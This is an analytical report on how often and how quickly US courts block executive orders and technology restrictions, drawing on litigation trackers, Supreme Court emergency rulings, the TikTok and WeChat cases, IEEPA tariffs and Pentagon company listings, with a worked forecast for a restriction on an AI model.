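A court can stop an order within days, long before a new president could revoke it. Published figures on how often this happens differ widely, but they can all be right because they count different things. Presidents reportedly won about 83% of court challenges to executive orders in the second half of the twentieth century. Challengers have won about two thirds of the decided cases against the second Trump administration, while that administration has won 80% to 90% of its emergency requests to the Supreme Court.

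### The record before 2025

Writers usually credit the 83% figure to Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003), a study of presidents acting alone that includes court challenges to executive orders from 1942 to 1998. The figure usually appears second-hand, so it is safer to read as "a large majority" than as a precise rate. *Judging the Margins* (Thunberg 2015) summarises Howell's findings without an overall percentage. It reports that presidents usually won in the district and appeals courts, and that only the Supreme Court noticeably constrained them. Howell argued that this was because courts rely on presidents to obey their rulings, and a president finds it harder to ignore the Supreme Court than a district judge. Since 2025 the pattern has reversed, and most defeats have come in the lower courts.

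Thunberg also describes two older studies, one of district judges and one of Supreme Court justices. Both found that judges deferred more to the president on foreign policy, and when the president was popular. This deference makes technology restrictions harder to challenge, because the government usually defends them on national security grounds. Even so, judges blocked the 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat.

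A high win rate for presidents can also include partial defeats. Zinno (2024), in *Executive Orders Under Judicial Scrutiny*, collected federal litigation over orders issued since 1945 and found that judges rarely ruled a whole order unconstitutional but routinely limited its scope. Thunberg gives the example of an order to shrink the federal workforce, which an appeals court accepted in 2000 while requiring agencies to base layoffs on merit. If a judge similarly narrowed an AI order, most users might get the product back even though the order stood.

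The older studies miss some challenges. The Federal Judicial Center notes that challengers sometimes attack a regulation issued under an executive order rather than the order itself. A study limited to executive orders would also omit a lawsuit over an is-informed letter. Even for the orders themselves, *Reviewing Presidential Orders* found only a "smattering" of precedents, most too specific to give much guidance.

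Zinno's most useful finding for forecasters is that judges appointed by a president of the same party as the order's author ruled for the government more often, particularly while that president was still in office and in cases since 2004. A forecaster who knows which judge has the case can therefore improve on the average over all judges.

### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Just Security, a law and policy website, has tracked legal challenges to the second Trump administration since January 2025. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reported that the total passed 1,000 in November 2026. Challengers had won 66% of the cases with a ruling in the district courts and 67% in the appeals courts, according to *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026). Results varied widely by subject, with the administration winning 51% of the cases about government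 structure and personnel and challengers winning 83% of the smaller number of environmental cases.

Other trackers have different totals, mostly because they cover different cases. The New York Times had counted more than 600 lawsuits by January 2026, according to Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2026). The largest group, 143, concerned cuts to federal funding. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker* covers only national security matters and lists 371 active cases. These cases are more like a challenge to a technology restriction, so a success rate for them alone would be more useful than the overall 66%.

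Counting cases without a clear winner can halve the challengers' success rate. On 28 August 2026, Just Security's *Litigation Tracker* listed 949 cases, of which challengers had won 293 and the government 160. Challengers had won 65% of the cases with a clear winner but only 31% of all cases, because 411 were still pending and others had closed or split. Farrier (2026) states in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism* that about 30% of district court decisions had gone against the administration. That figure probably also counts pending cases, since it is so close to 31%.

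Just Security also counts more than 100 lawsuits over the cancellation of student visa registrations as one case, and more than 700 over a policy of detaining immigrants without bond hearings as another. Judges ruled against the government in most or all of those 700, so counting them separately would make the challengers' success rate much higher. Grouping makes more sense for forecasting whether a policy will survive, because the 700 rulings all concern the same policy.

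### How quickly the first ruling comes

The time from filing to first ruling varies too much between individual cases to suggest a median, and Just Security's totals do not include one. Trump signed his first travel ban on 27 January 2017. Two Iraqis sued the next day, and a judge halted deportations under the ban that same day. By contrast, the National Association of the Deaf sued on 28 May 2025 over the White House's decision to stop providing sign-language interpreters at briefings, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction on 4 November, 160 days later.

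The main reason for the gap is urgency. People at risk of deportation that night needed a restraining order, while the association asked for a preliminary injunction, which involves fuller briefing. A company whose product has just gone offline could ask for either. A ruling on a restraining order within a week is plausible, but a ruling on a preliminary injunction would probably take one to several months.

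The data on the Supreme Court are better. Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, found that the Court took an average of 21 days to decide the Trump administration's emergency requests. The requests the Court granted to the second Trump administration took between 3 and 43 days, with a median of 18, calculated from the dates in Davis's case list. A single justice can also suspend the lower court's ruling while the Court considers the request, so a company can lose the protection of an injunction before the Court decides (Supreme Court Report, *Emergency Applications*).

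### The Supreme Court's emergency rulings

These emergency requests used to be rare. The second Trump administration filed its 41st on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the George W. Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in sixteen years.

Davis counted 19 wins for the administration among the 21 requests with a clear outcome (90%) in the term that ended in October 2025. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration's requests* gets 83% by dividing 19 full wins by 23 decided requests. The match with Howell's 83% is a coincidence. By 3 March 2026, the Court had sided with the administration 80% of the time, according to the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026).

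The administration lost two emergency requests at the Supreme Court within a week in December 2025. One was *Trump v. Illinois*, over sending the National Guard to the Chicago area. That request took 67 days, based on the dates in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025*, and the government could not carry out the deployment during that time. So even a government that usually wins such requests can be blocked for about two months if the Court does not act quickly.

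The Court may also have become more willing to intervene. Morales (2026), in *A Troubling Milestone*, attributes the growth in emergency rulings partly to the administration's defeats in lower courts and partly to the justices' readiness to step in. The Court granted 31 emergency applications from all applicants in the 2024 term and 21 in the 2025 term, according to Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, still well above the eight to ten that were usual five years earlier. Farrier cites research finding that the current justices are less likely to restrain a president of their own party, so the 80% to 90% rate may not apply to a future Democratic administration.

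### Why the rates differ so much

The table gives each rate from the challenger's side.

| Court and period | What was counted | Challengers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts, 1942–1998 (Howell) | Challenges to executive orders | about 17% |
| District courts, 2025–2026 (Just Security) | Cases with a ruling | 66% |
| Appeals courts, 2025–2026 (Just Security) | Cases with a ruling | 67% |
| Supreme Court, 2024–25 term (Davis) | The administration's emergency requests | 10% |
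| Supreme Court, to March 2026 (Brennan Center) | Emergency rulings | 20% |

Each side does best at the stage where it chooses the cases. Challengers decide which policies to sue over and often which court to use, and they have little reason to pay for a lawsuit they expect to lose. Goodman gives this as a possible reason for their 66%. The government then decides which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, so it can leave out its weakest cases. Farrier notes that it did not file emergency requests over most of its defeats.

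The number of wins also depends on what counts as a win. Just Security includes temporary restraining orders, and 138 of the 293 wins it counted in August 2026 were temporary blocks. By that standard, challengers of the 2017 travel ban won repeatedly, but the administration replaced the ban twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version 5 to 4 in 2018.

Even Supreme Court rulings can be hard to classify. In April 2025 the Court ordered the government to "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported to El Salvador. Davis's case list lists the government's request as granted because the Court granted a small part of it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s historic year of Supreme Court victories* calls the same ruling a key loss.

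Challengers also lose some early wins on appeal. Just Security's totals have no category for stayed rulings, but the 44 cases marked "Government Action Not Blocked (Pending Appeal)" allow a rough estimate. If all 44 were challengers' wins that a higher court had suspended, they would make up 13% of all challengers' wins, including the suspended ones. But the government probably won some of the 44 from the start, and other stayed rulings may be in different categories.

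The Supreme Court data point to a similar figure. The administration's 41 requests equal about one seventh of challengers' 293 wins, so if it won 80% of those requests, the Court suspended roughly 11% of the wins. But that is an average over all kinds of policy, and the government is more likely to appeal when it loses a case it considers important. The share also varies by lower court. About 70% of the Supreme Court's emergency orders in cases from the Washington, D.C. and West Coast appeals courts lifted the ruling below, compared with 57% in cases from the Richmond appeals court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*. An AI company based in California would probably sue in the Washington, D.C. or West Coast circuit.

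### A worked example

Suppose an agency bars foreign customers from using an AI model. A forecaster wants the chance that 60 days later a court will have blocked the restriction and no higher court will have suspended that ruling. Three things have to happen:

1. Someone sues in time. The company has a strong reason to, but it may prefer to negotiate with an agency it will need again. Say 60%.
2. The challenger wins an injunction. In Trump's first 100 days back in office, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed 51 cases, sought emergency relief in 38 and won at least some in 27, according to Cecillia Wang, its national legal director. That is 53% of all the cases it filed. The ACLU picks its cases carefully, and judges defer more on national security, so say 40%.
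3. The injunction stays in force. Suppose the government seeks a stay in half of such cases and gets one in 80% of those. Higher courts then suspend 40% of the injunctions, which leaves 60%.

The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 14%. Using the 66% success rate directly would overestimate it by a factor of more than four. Even if the company announces on the first day that it will sue, the estimate rises to only 24%.

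Each percentage assumes that the previous step has happened. Companies are more likely to sue when they have a strong case, so a forecaster who thinks the company will sue only if its lawyers are confident should lower the first percentage and raise the second. The 14% excludes other ways an order can end, such as withdrawal.

### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

In January 2025 Trump ordered the government to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States. Three district judges blocked the order nationwide. The government then asked the Supreme Court to limit those injunctions to the people and states that had sued, but did not ask it to decide whether the order was lawful.

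On 27 June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. The case began as a set of emergency requests, but the Court heard oral argument before ruling, so Davis excludes it from the administration's 90% success rate.

Challengers can still seek wide protection in at least three ways. They can bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. A state can argue that it needs a broad injunction to protect itself. Challengers can also ask a judge to cancel an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, though the Court left open whether judges can do this. Congress largely exempted export controls from that Act.

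For a restriction on a single company, *CASA* matters most when someone other than that company sues. If the restricted company wins an injunction, it can put its product back online for everyone, but if a single customer wins one, the company might not find it worth restarting the service for that customer alone. Forecasters should therefore check who sued before treating an injunction as the end of a restriction.

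*CASA* also makes success rates harder to compare over time. Just Security's 66% includes rulings from before and after June 2025, and a preliminary injunction issued since then will often protect fewer people.

### The IEEPA tariffs

Farrier notes that Trump's emergency tariffs were the first any president had imposed under IEEPA. They stayed in force through repeated court defeats.

On 1 February 2025, Trump ordered tariffs on goods from China, Canada and Mexico, citing emergencies that included drug trafficking. The tariff on China took effect on 4 February, and those on Canada and Mexico took effect on 4 March after a pause. On 2 April he also declared the trade deficit an emergency and announced tariffs on nearly every country, starting with a 10% rate on 5 April.

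Small businesses led by a wine importer, V.O.S. Selections, sued in the Court of International Trade on 14 April. The court ruled for them 44 days later, on 28 May. It found that IEEPA did not give the president unbounded power to set tariffs, and that the drug-trafficking tariffs did not deal with the emergency Trump had cited. It ordered the government to stop collecting the tariffs from anyone, not just the businesses that had sued.

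This order had almost no practical effect because the federal appeals court for trade cases suspended it the next day, and on 10 June extended the suspension until it could decide the appeal. By then, a district judge in Washington had granted a preliminary injunction in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The injunction covered only the two educational toy companies that had sued, and the judge put it on hold during the appeal.

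On 29 August the full appeals court ruled against the tariffs by 7 to 4. It also told the trade court to reconsider the nationwide injunction in light of *CASA*, which the Supreme Court had decided in the meantime. But it delayed the effect of its ruling so the government could go to the Supreme Court, and importers kept paying the tariffs as a result.

Congress did not end the tariffs either. In 2025 the Senate voted to terminate two of the emergencies behind them, one concerning Canada and the other Brazil. Republican leaders in the House blocked a similar vote until February 2026, when some of their members helped Democrats force one. Farrier judged that the majorities were too slim to override a veto.

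The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025 and ruled against the tariffs on 20 February 2026, by 6 to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when Congress has delegated tariff powers, it has done so explicitly and with strict limits. By then the tariffs had been in force for the following periods:

| Tariffs on | Took effect | Days in force by 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 February 2025 | 381 |
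| Canada and Mexico | 4 March 2025 | 353 |
| Most other countries | 5 April 2025 | 321 |

The trade court had ruled against the tariffs 268 days earlier. About 70% of the China tariff's time in force came after that ruling.

An AI company might get relief sooner than importers did, because it cannot easily win back customers who leave while its product is offline. Importers could ask for their money back later, so they had less urgent need for an immediate block. But courts may be more cautious about lifting a national security restriction, even for a few weeks, because the company could not undo any access foreign users had in the meantime.

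On the day of the ruling, Trump announced replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Customs officials stopped collecting the IEEPA tariffs on 24 February, and the new 10% tariff on most imports took effect the same day. The replacement's duration was easier to forecast because section 122 limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

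## Lawsuits over app bans and other technology restrictions

Most lawsuits against presidents concern funding, government jobs or immigration, so general success rates are only a loose guide to what happens when the government bans an app. The table covers 13 US restrictions on technology products or companies that someone challenged in court. Three of them rest on acts of Congress: those on Kaspersky and Huawei, and the 2024 TikTok law. These three show how much a statute helps the government, though they are not sudden restrictions. "About" marks a rounded figure.

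| Restriction | Legal basis | Days from lawsuit to first ruling | Winner of first ruling | Final fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls: order to sell wind-farm companies (2012) | Defense Production Act | about 160 | Government | Ralls won on appeal in 2014; settled in 2015 |
| Kaspersky: antivirus software barred from federal systems (2017) | Agency directive, then act of Congress | about 160 | Government | In force; wider sales ban in 2024 |
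| Huawei: equipment barred from federal contracts (2018) | Act of Congress | about 350 | Government | In force |
| WeChat: app ban (2020) | IEEPA | 29 | Challengers | Never took effect; revoked June 2021 |
| TikTok: app ban (2020) | IEEPA | 9 | Challengers | Never took effect; revoked June 2021 |
| Xiaomi: phone maker barred to US investors (2021) | Pentagon list under a 1999 law; IEEPA | about 40 | Challenger | Delisted May 2021 |
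| Luokung: mapping firm barred to US investors (2021) | Same as Xiaomi | about 60 | Challenger | Dropped June 2021 |
| China Telecom: loss of US operating licence (2021) | Communications Act | about 20 | Government | Upheld in 2022; in force |
| Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that hides the source of cryptocurrency (2022) | IEEPA | about 340 | Government | Users won on appeal in 2024; lifted March 2025 |
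| TikTok: divestiture law (2024) | Act of Congress | about 210 | Government | Upheld January 2025; ownership deal January 2026 |
| Hesai: maker of laser sensors for cars (2024) | Pentagon list under a 2021 law | about 420 | Government | Won on appeal August 2026; still listed then |
| DJI: drone maker (2024) | Same as Hesai | about 340 | Government | Partly won on appeal August 2026; still listed then |
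| WuXi AppTec: biotechnology firm (2026) | Same as Hesai | 60 or fewer | Challenger | Injunction August 2026 |

Challengers won the first ruling in five of the 13 cases, all within about two months of suing. The government won the other eight, seven of them after five months or more. Challengers did better in early rulings largely because companies with strong, urgent cases ask for preliminary injunctions. The pattern is still useful to a forecaster, because no challenger in the table that had waited much longer than two months for a first ruling went on to win it.

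### The 2020 orders against WeChat and TikTok

On 6 August 2020 President Trump signed two orders under IEEPA against apps owned by Chinese companies, one covering ByteDance's video app TikTok and the other covering Tencent's messaging and payment app WeChat. Neither order prohibited anything at first, because the Commerce Department had 45 days to list the transactions it would ban. That is longer than the roughly 30 days that define a sudden restriction, and it let opponents sue before anyone lost access.

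WeChat's users, rather than its owner, Tencent, sued on 21 August. On 18 September, the Commerce Department published the list of transactions it would prohibit from 20 September. App stores would have to drop WeChat, and US companies could no longer host it or carry its traffic. Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban on 19 September, after hearings on three consecutive days.

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that banning WeChat raised serious free speech questions under the First Amendment. WeChat had 19 million regular US users, and many Chinese speakers among them had no practical substitute. One plaintiff ran a mental health charity that counselled mostly elderly clients through the app and stored their records there. Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that China's activities raised significant security concerns,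 but she saw "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. She also pointed to obvious alternatives, such as keeping the app off government devices.

The choice of court probably helped. Judges on the West Coast can grant an injunction when a challenger raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from the ban than the government would from a delay. Judges in Washington, D.C. lean towards requiring challengers to show clearly that they will probably win. An AI company or its customers could often choose between the two.

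Beeler made the injunction nationwide because WeChat is a network and a partial injunction would not remedy the harm. That reasoning might survive the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *CASA*, which still allows injunctions broad enough to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI model, since one customer can use a chatbot even if others cannot.

TikTok sued on 18 September, the day Commerce published its list of prohibitions. The first would have removed the app from US app stores at 11:59 p.m. on 27 September. Judge Carl Nichols heard arguments that day and blocked the removal hours before the deadline. The remaining prohibitions, which would have shut TikTok down, were due to take effect on 12 November. On 30 October a judge in Pennsylvania blocked all of them at the request of three TikTok users.

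The government appealed but announced on 17 November that it would comply in the meantime. Nichols issued his own injunction against the remaining prohibitions on 7 December, in case a higher court lifted the Pennsylvania one. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that even a brief shutdown would do lasting damage. TikTok was gaining 424,000 US users a day when Trump signed the order, and people who leave a social network rarely return. The company also had evidence that uncertainty was already driving creators and fans to other platforms, so an order can hurt a company even if its users never lose access.

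President Biden revoked both orders on 9 June 2021 and replaced them with a general review of apps linked to foreign adversaries (White House, *Executive Order 14034*, 2021). The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* dates the revocation to January 2021, which would shorten the orders' legal duration by more than four months. Executive Order 14034 also revoked a January 2021 order that, according to Davis Polk (2021), covered eight other apps. That order had lasted 155 days without a comparable court fight. The injunctions kept WeChat and TikTok available, but the orders ended because a new president wanted a different policy.

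Biden left another TikTok order in place. Trump had issued it on 14 August 2020 under the law on foreign investment reviews, telling ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business by 12 November. Officials extended the deadline to 27 November and then to 4 December. No sale followed, and the order had not been revoked when Trump amended it in September 2025.

### IEEPA's exemption for informational materials

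Since 1977 IEEPA has barred presidents from using it to restrict personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. Congress added an exemption for informational materials in 1988, after the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Under this exemption, presidents may not regulate the import or export of such materials "directly or indirectly". In 1994 Congress added CDs and CD-ROMs to the law's examples of informational materials and made clear that the exemption applies regardless of format or medium.

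The 2020 TikTok cases depended on how the judges interpreted the word "indirectly". The government argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses, such as contracts to host the app. Both judges rejected this argument, for different reasons.

In Pennsylvania, Judge Wendy Beetlestone found that the ban would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos and other material through TikTok. According to ASIL Insights (2021), she accused the government of ignoring Congress's deliberate choice of the word "indirectly". She thought the ban's effect on information was far from incidental, though an incidental effect would not have been enough for her.

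Nichols thought a ban regulates information indirectly only if controlling information is one of its goals. Trump's order and a Commerce memorandum gave two goals, keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda from Americans. Both involved information, and the memorandum defined the data to include text, images, video and audio. Nichols compared the ban to closing a newspaper. The government might be able to close one for smuggling drugs, but it could not use IEEPA to close one for spreading Russian propaganda, even by cutting off its paper and ink.

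He drew on an earlier case in which travel restrictions stopped a businessman from going to Cuba to buy political posters, even though the exemption let him import them. The appeals court upheld the restrictions because the government aimed to deprive Cuba of hard currency, and the effect on posters was incidental.

The two tests could lead to different rulings on a ban of an AI model. If the government used IEEPA to ban a foreign chatbot and cited propaganda, the ban would be vulnerable under both. If it cited only the risk that the model would help people carry out cyberattacks, the ban would have a better chance of surviving under Nichols's test. It would still be vulnerable under Beetlestone's, because it would stop users from exchanging text with the chatbot. No appeals court decided between the two tests before Biden revoked the orders.

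The WeChat users argued that the ban unlawfully restricted personal communications under IEEPA. Beeler was more cautious on this argument than either of the other judges, and could not conclude on the evidence before her that the users would probably win on it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020) noted how differently the two sets of litigation had developed, with TikTok's centering on the wording of a statute and WeChat's on free speech.

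The exemption restricts only the president's powers under IEEPA, so a company can't rely on it directly against an is-informed letter.

### The 2024 TikTok law and the 2026 deal

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and ByteDance, so the government could restrict the app without relying on IEEPA, and IEEPA's exemption didn't apply. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating the app unless its owners sold it in a "qualified divestiture". To qualify, a sale needed the president's determination that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app or have an operational relationship with it. The prohibition took effect on 19 January 2025, 270 days after the law was signed.

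TikTok and a group of users challenged the law mainly on free-speech grounds. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the law needed close constitutional scrutiny but upheld it. The challengers then asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction, and the justices decided to hear the full case, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains. They heard arguments on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law 9 to 0 a week later, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Court acknowledged that TikTok offered 170 million Americans a distinctive outlet for expression but described Congress's concerns about data collection as "well-supported", as Bomboy (2025) reported in *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*.

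TikTok went offline for US users on the night of 18 January, shortly before the prohibition began. It was back after 14 hours, according to ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026), because Trump, who was about to take office, had promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google, which had removed the app on 18 January, did not restore it until 13 February, as Hoffman (2025) reported in *TikTok returns to Apple, Google app stores*.

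Trump ordered the Justice Department on 20 January not to enforce the law, but the app stores waited another 24 days to restore TikTok. They did so after receiving a letter of assurance from Attorney General Pam Bondi, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple, Google restore TikTok app in US after Trump halts enforcement*. TikTok, which was losing its users, had been willing to resume service on a public promise, but Apple and Google were larger companies with less to gain and wanted more assurance. After an AI order, a developer might likewise want to restore its model before its cloud providers were willing to host it.

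The first enforcement pause ran until 5 April 2025. Trump extended it to 19 June, then to 17 September and then to 16 December, each time on the day of the deadline or the day before. A forecaster would therefore have been wrong to treat each deadline as a likely shutdown date.

The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025), which Trump signed on 25 September, was the final pause. It barred enforcement for 120 days, until 23 January 2026, and protected companies from later penalties for anything they had done since the law took effect. The pauses worked because the law gave the attorney general sole authority to enforce it. If private parties had been able to sue, Apple and Google might well have kept the app out of their stores.

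The same order declared a planned deal a qualified divestiture. Under the deal, TikTok's US business would go to a joint venture in which ByteDance and its affiliates held less than 20%. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause ended. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together took 45%.

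It is less clear whether the deal satisfied the law. The new company planned to retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data, and Oracle would oversee the storage of Americans' data. But ByteDance's global TikTok business continued to run e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the US platform, according to KION. Some experts doubted that this met the law's requirement to end any operational relationship. For forecasting, the president's decision mattered more than those doubts, because he had the power to declare the requirement met.

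The next table gives both durations for each measure. For the three 2020 orders, legal duration starts on the day Trump signed them.

| Measure | Dates | Legal duration | Effective duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat order | 6 August 2020 to 9 June 2021 | 307 days | None |
| TikTok order | 6 August 2020 to 9 June 2021 | 307 days | None |
| Order to sell TikTok's US business | From 14 August 2020 | More than five years | None |
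| 2024 law, as applied to TikTok | 19 January 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 368 days | 14 hours for existing users; 26 days for app-store downloads |

The law that the Supreme Court upheld had almost the same effect on existing users as the orders that courts blocked. The president's willingness to enforce the law mattered more than the ruling.

### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies

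Eight of the 13 restrictions did not threaten to take a product away from the public, and five of those were Pentagon listings. Under a 2021 defence act, the Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company cannot get contracts from the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and it loses access to some Energy Department funding. Shops can still sell its products, although other rules may apply. DJI, for example, faces separate restrictions in the US market (McNabb 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

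In November 2020 Trump used IEEPA to bar Americans from investing in companies on an earlier Pentagon list, created under a 1999 law. The Pentagon added Xiaomi and Luokung to the list on 14 January 2021, six days before he left office. Xiaomi won an injunction in March. The Pentagon had relied largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, and the judge found this evidence far too weak. The same judge granted Luokung an injunction in May. The Biden administration did not keep either company on the list.

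Hesai's case moved much more slowly. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That August, government lawyers had reportedly concluded that they could not win, and the Pentagon was planning to remove the company, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. The Pentagon withdrew the listing in October but immediately relisted Hesai with additional reasons. The first listing formally lasted 258 days, but Hesai got no relief when it ended. A forecaster who relied on the August report would have correctly predicted the withdrawal but wrongly expected it to get Hesai off the list.

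A district judge upheld the new listing in July 2025. Hesai won its appeal on 18 August 2026, 930 days after the Pentagon first listed it. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before making a final decision. But the judges left the listing in force while the Pentagon corrected the error. The Pentagon had also put Hesai on a new list in June 2026.

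DJI had lost on a similar complaint four days earlier, before a panel that included the judge who wrote the Hesai opinion. To be entitled to a hearing, a company has to show that the government damaged more than its reputation. Hesai met that test by pointing out that listing automatically shut it out of government contracts. DJI argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its chosen business, which was hard to believe because it had 90% of the world's consumer drone market, by one estimate the judges cited. DJI had mentioned the ban on Defense Department contracts but had not based its argument on the ban, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

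In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted another of DJI's arguments. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the district judge had upheld the finding based on other evidence and the government's legal briefs. The appeals court ruled that judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. It sent the case back for the district judge to examine the blacked-out explanation, which may be sufficient to support the finding.

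WuXi AppTec got a better result, and much sooner. The Pentagon published its new list on 8 June 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026). Sixty days later, a judge in Washington barred the Pentagon from enforcing WuXi's listing. He concluded that all three of the Pentagon's reasons for the listing were factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

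### What separated winners from losers

Outcomes in the first table differ most clearly by whether Congress had specifically approved the restriction. Challengers lost outright in all three cases where it had. They won at least part of nine of the other ten cases, and six of those wins led to a court blocking the restriction or the government lifting it. Kaspersky's challenge shows how approval by Congress helps the government. The company contested a Homeland Security directive against its software, but Congress had by then written a ban into law, so striking down the directive would have done Kaspersky little good.

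A broad statute protects a government restriction in court less well than one that names the product. In the Tornado Cash case, IEEPA let the Treasury block foreign "property", but the appeals court ruled that this did not include blockchain programs that nobody owns or can change. In the 2020 TikTok case, the government had a valid emergency and broad powers, but an explicit exemption limited those powers.

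The factual record mattered almost as much. Weak evidence helped defeat the restrictions on WeChat, Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi. In the TikTok case, Nichols also faulted Commerce for not considering the obvious alternative of imposing the ban only if the sale of TikTok's US business fell through. A win over weak evidence may be temporary, because an agency can repair some of these faults by issuing a new decision with better reasons, as the Pentagon tried to do with Hesai.

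Free-speech claims have had mixed results. WeChat users won with one and TikTok lost with one in 2025, though both restrictions would have cut users off from a major channel of communication. TikTok was challenging a statute, and the Supreme Court found the government's evidence convincing. The WeChat users were challenging an executive order, and the government had little evidence about WeChat itself. Judges seem to examine the government's evidence more closely when they hear a free-speech claim, but the claim doesn't seem to decide the case by itself.

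The reason a challenger won also affected what it got. All six challengers whose restrictions were blocked or lifted had persuaded judges that the government lacked authority, lacked evidence or had probably violated free speech. Ralls, Hesai and DJI won because the government had not given them a proper hearing or had not properly explained its decision, and none of them got immediate relief from the restriction. News that a company has "won its appeal" is therefore weak evidence that the restriction will end soon.

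The most successful arguments may not be available against an export-control order on an AI model. Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi all relied on the statute ordinarily used to challenge arbitrary agency decisions, and Congress largely exempted export controls from that statute. The table has only three other cases in which a challenger got a restriction blocked or lifted. An agency that acts overnight will often have little evidence on record to support its decision, but a judge may have less power to object to that when the order is an export control.

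### How far judges defer on national security

The government mainly argues in these cases that judges are poorly placed to second-guess predictions about foreign threats. The Supreme Court has described such predictions as "delicate, complex" and involving "large elements of prophecy". Officials also have classified information and are accountable for security failures. If a judge wrongly lets an app stay online, nobody can retrieve the data that a foreign government collects in the meantime.

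Modest evidence can satisfy a judge. One of the findings against DJI relied on a news article reporting that China had recognised the company as one of 1,636 technology centres, a status that came with subsidies. The article did not directly show that DJI had received those subsidies, but the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's inference that it had. After DJI lost earlier in the district court, the law firm White & Case advised that companies need the right factual record to overcome judges' strong deference to the government.

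Critics reply that judges can defer on how serious a threat is and still check the government's facts, legal authority and procedure. The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in Hesai's case. The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to China, but it could not explain how this applied to Hesai, which already knew it was a target. Judges can excuse a lack of notice when the government has a specific need to act quickly, as when officials seized a yacht that its owner could have moved. An agency could make a stronger version of that argument about an AI model that users might copy before an order took effect.

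The first table partly supports each side. In the ten cases without specific approval from Congress, the government won five of the first rulings. Appeals courts later reversed four of those five at least in part, each time on legal or procedural grounds rather than by rejecting the government's claim of a security threat. The exception was China Telecom, whose licence the Federal Communications Commission revoked after letting the company respond in writing and compiling a detailed record. Deference seems to help the government most when it has already taken steps like these.

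Deference also affects what happens after the government loses. In Ralls, Hesai and DJI, the government lost on appeal, but its measure stayed in place because of security concerns or the need for further proceedings. In April 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, as Berg (2026) reported in *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ*.

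### How much 13 cases can show

Court rulings blocked or led to the lifting of six of the 13 restrictions, or 46%. A standard formula for small samples gives a 95% range of 23% to 71%. Leaving out the three restrictions that Congress approved raises the rate to 60%, with a range of 31% to 83%. Challengers won an early ruling within about two months in five of those ten cases, or 50%, with a range of 24% to 76%. A forecaster who starts with a 40% chance that a lawsuit will lead to an injunction has little reason to change that estimate.

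These ranges are too narrow because the formula treats the cases as independent. Trump signed the WeChat and TikTok orders on the same day. The same judge ruled for Xiaomi and Luokung within two months, on similar evidence, and the Hesai, DJI and WuXi cases all concern the same list. The ten cases therefore amount to roughly six separate tests of the government's powers.

The sample also leaves out companies that never sued. The Pentagon's list had grown to 188 companies by June 2026, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*, and the table includes only three of them. Companies with weak cases are less likely to sue, and when they sue and lose, their defeats attract less attention. If we know nothing else about a newly listed company, the chance that a court will block its listing is probably far below 60%.

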